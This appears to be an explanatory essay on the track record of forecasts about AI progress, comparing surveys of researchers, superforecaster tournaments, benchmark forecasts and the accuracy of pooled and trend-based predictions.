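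Where respondents had studied as undergraduates mattered far more. As a group, those who had studied in Asia gave a 50% chance of such machines within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave a 50% chance within 74. With other factors held constant, the dates given by the North American graduates were nearly three times as far away. Many of the Asian graduates had since moved abroad, so people who read the same papers and went to the same conferences could differ by more than 40 years.

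The table shows how many years from 2016 each group thought it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do a job better and more cheaply than people.

| Job | Studied in Asia | Studied in Europe | Studied in North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| Retail salesperson | 10 | 19 | 20 |
| Surgeon | 31 | 46 | 41 |
| AI researcher | 109 | 80 | 124 |
| Every occupation | 104 | 131 | 169 |

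The groups almost agreed about truck drivers. In 2016 companies were already testing self-driving vehicles, so respondents had some evidence. They disagreed most about distant events, for which they had almost no evidence. The Asian graduates gave 2046 as the date for high-level machine intelligence, close to the 2047 that researchers as a whole gave in 2023. But they also expected machines to be able to replace shop assistants by 2026, which looks too early, so they may just have been more optimistic.

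Specialists in different branches of AI disagreed much less. Grace and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, in which the median date for a nearly identical question was 2065 among roboticists and 2061 among AI experts. The comparable date for the machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 was 2057. Walsh also polled non-experts with an interest in AI. Nobody can yet check how accurate forecasts like these are.

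### Experts, non-experts and a spreadsheet error

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) compared experts with non-experts, using 95 predictions of human-level AI published since the 1950s. About a third of the expert predictions put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts' dates were indistinguishable from the non-experts', and also from those of 15 old predictions that had already failed.

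Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. In May 2016, Grace pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that their published spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded how each person had arrived at a predicted date. One of its labels, "expert authority", covered experts who gave a date without explaining it and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. An AI researcher who supported a date with an argument therefore counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

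Sorting the predictions by occupation gives a different result. The median dates in the table come from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* and cover predictions made since 2000. Armstrong calculated the percentages after Grace told him about the error. AGI researchers work specifically on artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with abilities as broad as a person's.

| Group | Median date | 10–25 years away | More than 75 years away |
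|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

People closer to the work expected human-level AI sooner, with futurists as the exception. Those closer to the work may have known something that others didn't. But AI Impacts points out that the same pattern would appear even if neither group knew more than the other, because the people most hopeful about a field are the ones who choose to work in it. The data are also sparse, and the predictions were made over a period of at least 12 years, so some people had seen more progress than others.

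People still cite Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper for the claim that AI experts predict no better than anyone else. The paper didn't test that claim, because almost none of the predicted dates had arrived, and the tests it did run were flawed. Its theoretical argument is sounder. It draws on psychological research which finds that experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Researchers get this feedback when they predict next year's test scores but not when they predict human-level AI for 2050, so specialists ought to do best on short-term questions.

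### The Hypermind contest of 2021

In the summer of 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays its users for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any AI system would achieve on each of four benchmarks by the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025.

| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
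|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve problems from high-school mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions, up to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognise what is happening in a video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | Recognise photographs altered to fool a network | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Both large misses were about language models, as in the 2016 survey. According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had considered a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. The computer science students who tried the problems when the benchmark was new scored between 40% and 90%.

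The MATH error was so large partly by chance. The score of 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, which Google announced on the day the forecasts fell due. Until then the best score had been about 7%. If Google had announced Minerva a day later, the forecasts would have been about six points too high. But the forecasters had also given almost no chance to a jump that large, and such jumps do happen in AI.

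Steinhardt, who understood the technology, had expected even less progress than the contest's forecasters, whose errors are sometimes blamed on their being outsiders who didn't understand it. He was startled that they put MATH above 50% by 2025, and wrote that he had expected the problems to stay hard for some time. He thought that most of his colleagues would have been more pessimistic than he was, and at least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. He also paid about $2,500 for a prediction about 2026 from Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. They gave about a one-in-four chance that the best score would be above 50% by then, but Minerva reached that level in 2022.

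This is the closest thing to a measured win for outsiders over specialists, but it is weak evidence because Steinhardt had not written down his own prediction before he saw the forecasts, and he was judging his colleagues' views from conversations. A year later he tested himself properly by publishing probabilities for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the best MMLU score, 86.4%, at the 66th, both well within the range he expected.

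Hypermind's users again did badly on MMLU, with a median forecast of 72.5%. Steinhardt had said in advance that this was too low. Two research groups had each published an improvement, and he calculated that combining the two would give 74.2% without any further advance. Such knowledge is hard to get without following the research closely, and here it led to a better forecast.

However, Steinhardt's forecast was slightly worse than the pooled forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions. He was also comparing only two results, both of which depended on language models. Steinhardt thinks specialists do much better when they have to write down probabilities than when they give an opinion in casual conversation, and his own improvement fits that. But by July 2022 he had also seen Minerva, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from writing down probabilities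 and how much from the shock of seeing Minerva.

### Specialists and superforecasters in 2022

The same year, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger comparison, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biological threats, and the rest were superforecasters. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a US government forecasting tournament on world politics. Over four months, the participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organisers rewarded them both for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

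By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* lists the probabilities each group had given to four AI outcomes that occurred. QuALITY, the third in the table, tests understanding of long passages of text.

| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
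|---|---|---|
| Level reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Level reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Level reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists did better on all four, but neither group did well. If each figure is treated as a forecast of a yes-or-no event, the specialists' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, both far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. Both groups also greatly underestimated training costs.

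One possible explanation for the specialists' lead, which gives them little credit for foresight, is that they heard the news sooner. The first forecasts were due in about July 2022, just after Google announced Minerva. The superforecasters then saw only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%, although Minerva had already reached 50%. Steinhardt suggests that the AI specialists may have done better because they knew about Minerva. This can't be the whole explanation, because the superforecasters had until October to update their forecasts, and their final ones were still lower than the specialists'.

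The other possible explanation is optimism. If a list contains only surprising events that happened, whoever gave the highest probabilities will look best, whether or not they had good reasons. The climate questions help to check this because progress there was slower than both groups expected. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million.

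Specialists in both AI and climate technology expected more progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in climate technology. This pattern would appear if hopeful people became specialists and their hopes happened to be justified only in AI. Hinton's forecast about radiologists had the same optimistic bias and turned out worse. Steinhardt's calculation about MMLU reflected real knowledge, but we can't tell from four successes in one fast-moving area whether the AI specialists' accuracy came from knowledge or hope.

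Across all 38 questions, most of which were not about AI, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. The two groups both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

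### Forecasts for a single year

A more recent survey, run by the website AI Digest, covered a shorter period. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would be at the end of 2025. Almost three-quarters said they had worked on or studied AI, though most of those had five years' experience or less. Epoch AI compared the survey's median forecasts with what happened.

| Measure | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
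|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

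These forecasts are much better than those of 2021, and the errors on benchmarks were in both directions. Respondents could also give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across seven questions, an average of 77% of the ranges contained it, which is good calibration. The worst result was on revenue, where only 58% of the ranges contained the answer. An outdated starting figure in the survey caused part of that error, but Epoch AI calculates that most respondents would have guessed too low even with the right figure, because they expected revenue to double or triple and it grew almost fivefold.

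Recent news again had a large effect on forecasts. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. Forecasts made before the announcement were too low, and those made afterwards were slightly too high. The Epoch AI researcher who wrote the comparison also overreacted, despite being very close to the benchmark, predicting in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50% and considering even 75% reasonable. The crowd's forecast of 40% was almost exactly right.

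The survey had no comparison group of outsiders, so it can't show that specialists make better forecasts of this kind than other people. It does show that a group in which most people had AI experience can predict scores on existing benchmarks well a year ahead, once those scores have begun to rise.

### A Millennium Prize problem

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, includes outsiders. Every month the institute asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public a set of questions, and it pays them partly by accuracy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, with 339 experts. Only some of these experts are insiders, because they are a mix of highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers.

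One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these seven problems, only one of which had been solved. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, with a quarter of experts above 81% and a quarter below 30%. For 2030, Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives medians of 20.4% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median date among 17 people was December 2035 for a stricter version, in which the AI had to work independently.

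The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven. As Mowshowitz reported, Alpöge released a proof in November 2026 that he had found with Claude, less than a year and a half after the panel answered. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution nobody could date, because it depended on an insight that might come at any time. They added that its age suggested it was probably not about to be solved. The panel's experts had far better evidence than Armstrong and Sotala had, and still thought a solution by 2030 unlikely.

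Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His main reason was that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had said at the beginning of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Hassabis was a chief executive with a product to sell, but Mayland believed him more than most of the panel did. The date Hassabis suggested, around the middle of 2026, was a few months before the Riemann proof. But that proof came from Anthropic, and press reports had suggested that Hassabis meant a different problem, the Navier–Stokes equation. His remark was closer to the actual timing than the panel's median, though a single case isn't enough to show that such remarks are generally reliable.

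The question is not settled yet. Mayland noticed that the Clay institute waits at least two years after a solution appears in a suitable publication, and that mathematicians must generally accept it. He therefore gave only 2% for the end of 2027, which will probably earn him an excellent score even though the Riemann proof came out a year before the deadline. The wait was seven years for the one problem solved earlier. If it were that long again, everyone who gave a low probability for 2030 would also score well. A Brier score measures accuracy on the question as written, which isn't always the question readers care about.

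The panel's other early results are consistent with the tournament's. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This was less dramatic than it sounds, because the set had only 15 problems. A reader of the article pointed out that earlier models had together already solved three, and that GPT-5.2 solved five.

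In spring 2026 the panel predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The best model at the time was at 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, a new measurement put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

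As with the 2016 milestones, the first results can make forecasters look more cautious than they were. But the panel's answers show that the gap between specialists and superforecasters has narrowed. Superforecasters now expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks reliably in 2028, while specialists expect this in 2030. Murphy and colleagues found no consistent differences between computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers. Members of the public expected slower progress on most questions.

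### Trends and pooled forecasts

In the 2022 tournament, the typical specialist or superforecaster did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had similarly found in 2005 that experts on politics did worse than crude extrapolation. The formulas were hard to beat in the tournament because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen.

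Extrapolating from past scores would have failed on the MATH benchmark. The paper that introduced it reported that scores rose very slowly as models grew, and warned that bigger models alone would not be enough. That was a fair reading of the trend, but a year and a half later Minerva scored seven times the previous best. Trends are most useful where many small improvements add up, as with the computation used in training, and least useful when scores are near zero, because a model's failure on almost every problem gives little indication of how close it is to succeeding.

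Pooling helped more. Taking the median of the tournament's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical participant, far more than the difference between specialists and superforecasters. Even so, the pooled forecasts did not beat the trend. The reason pooling works is easiest to see with averages:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

The spread is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their own average. If the right answer is 50 and three people say 30, 40 and 80, their average squared error is 467 and the spread is also 467, so the average forecast is exactly right. If they say 10, 13 and 20 instead, the average squared error is 1,290 and the spread is only 18, so averaging the forecasts barely helps. The MATH forecasts of 2021 were like the second case. Forecasters who read the same papers and see the same low scores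 tend to be wrong in the same direction, and adding more such forecasters doesn't correct the error.

A specialist helps such a group most by supplying information the others lack, such as a result announced last week or a pair of methods that nobody has yet combined. Some of the best information never reaches the group. One participant in the 2022 tournament wrote that he had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score months before the public did. Forecasts by people who are free to take part may therefore understate what the closest insiders know.

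Short-term accuracy is also a poor guide to whose long-term forecasts to believe. In the tournament, people's scores on the resolved questions barely correlated with their views on long-term risks. In Epoch AI's comparison, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted 2025 benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. A reader in 2017 who knew exactly who had best predicted ImageNet scores probably still could not have judged whether to believe the researchers who said 2046 or those who said 2090.
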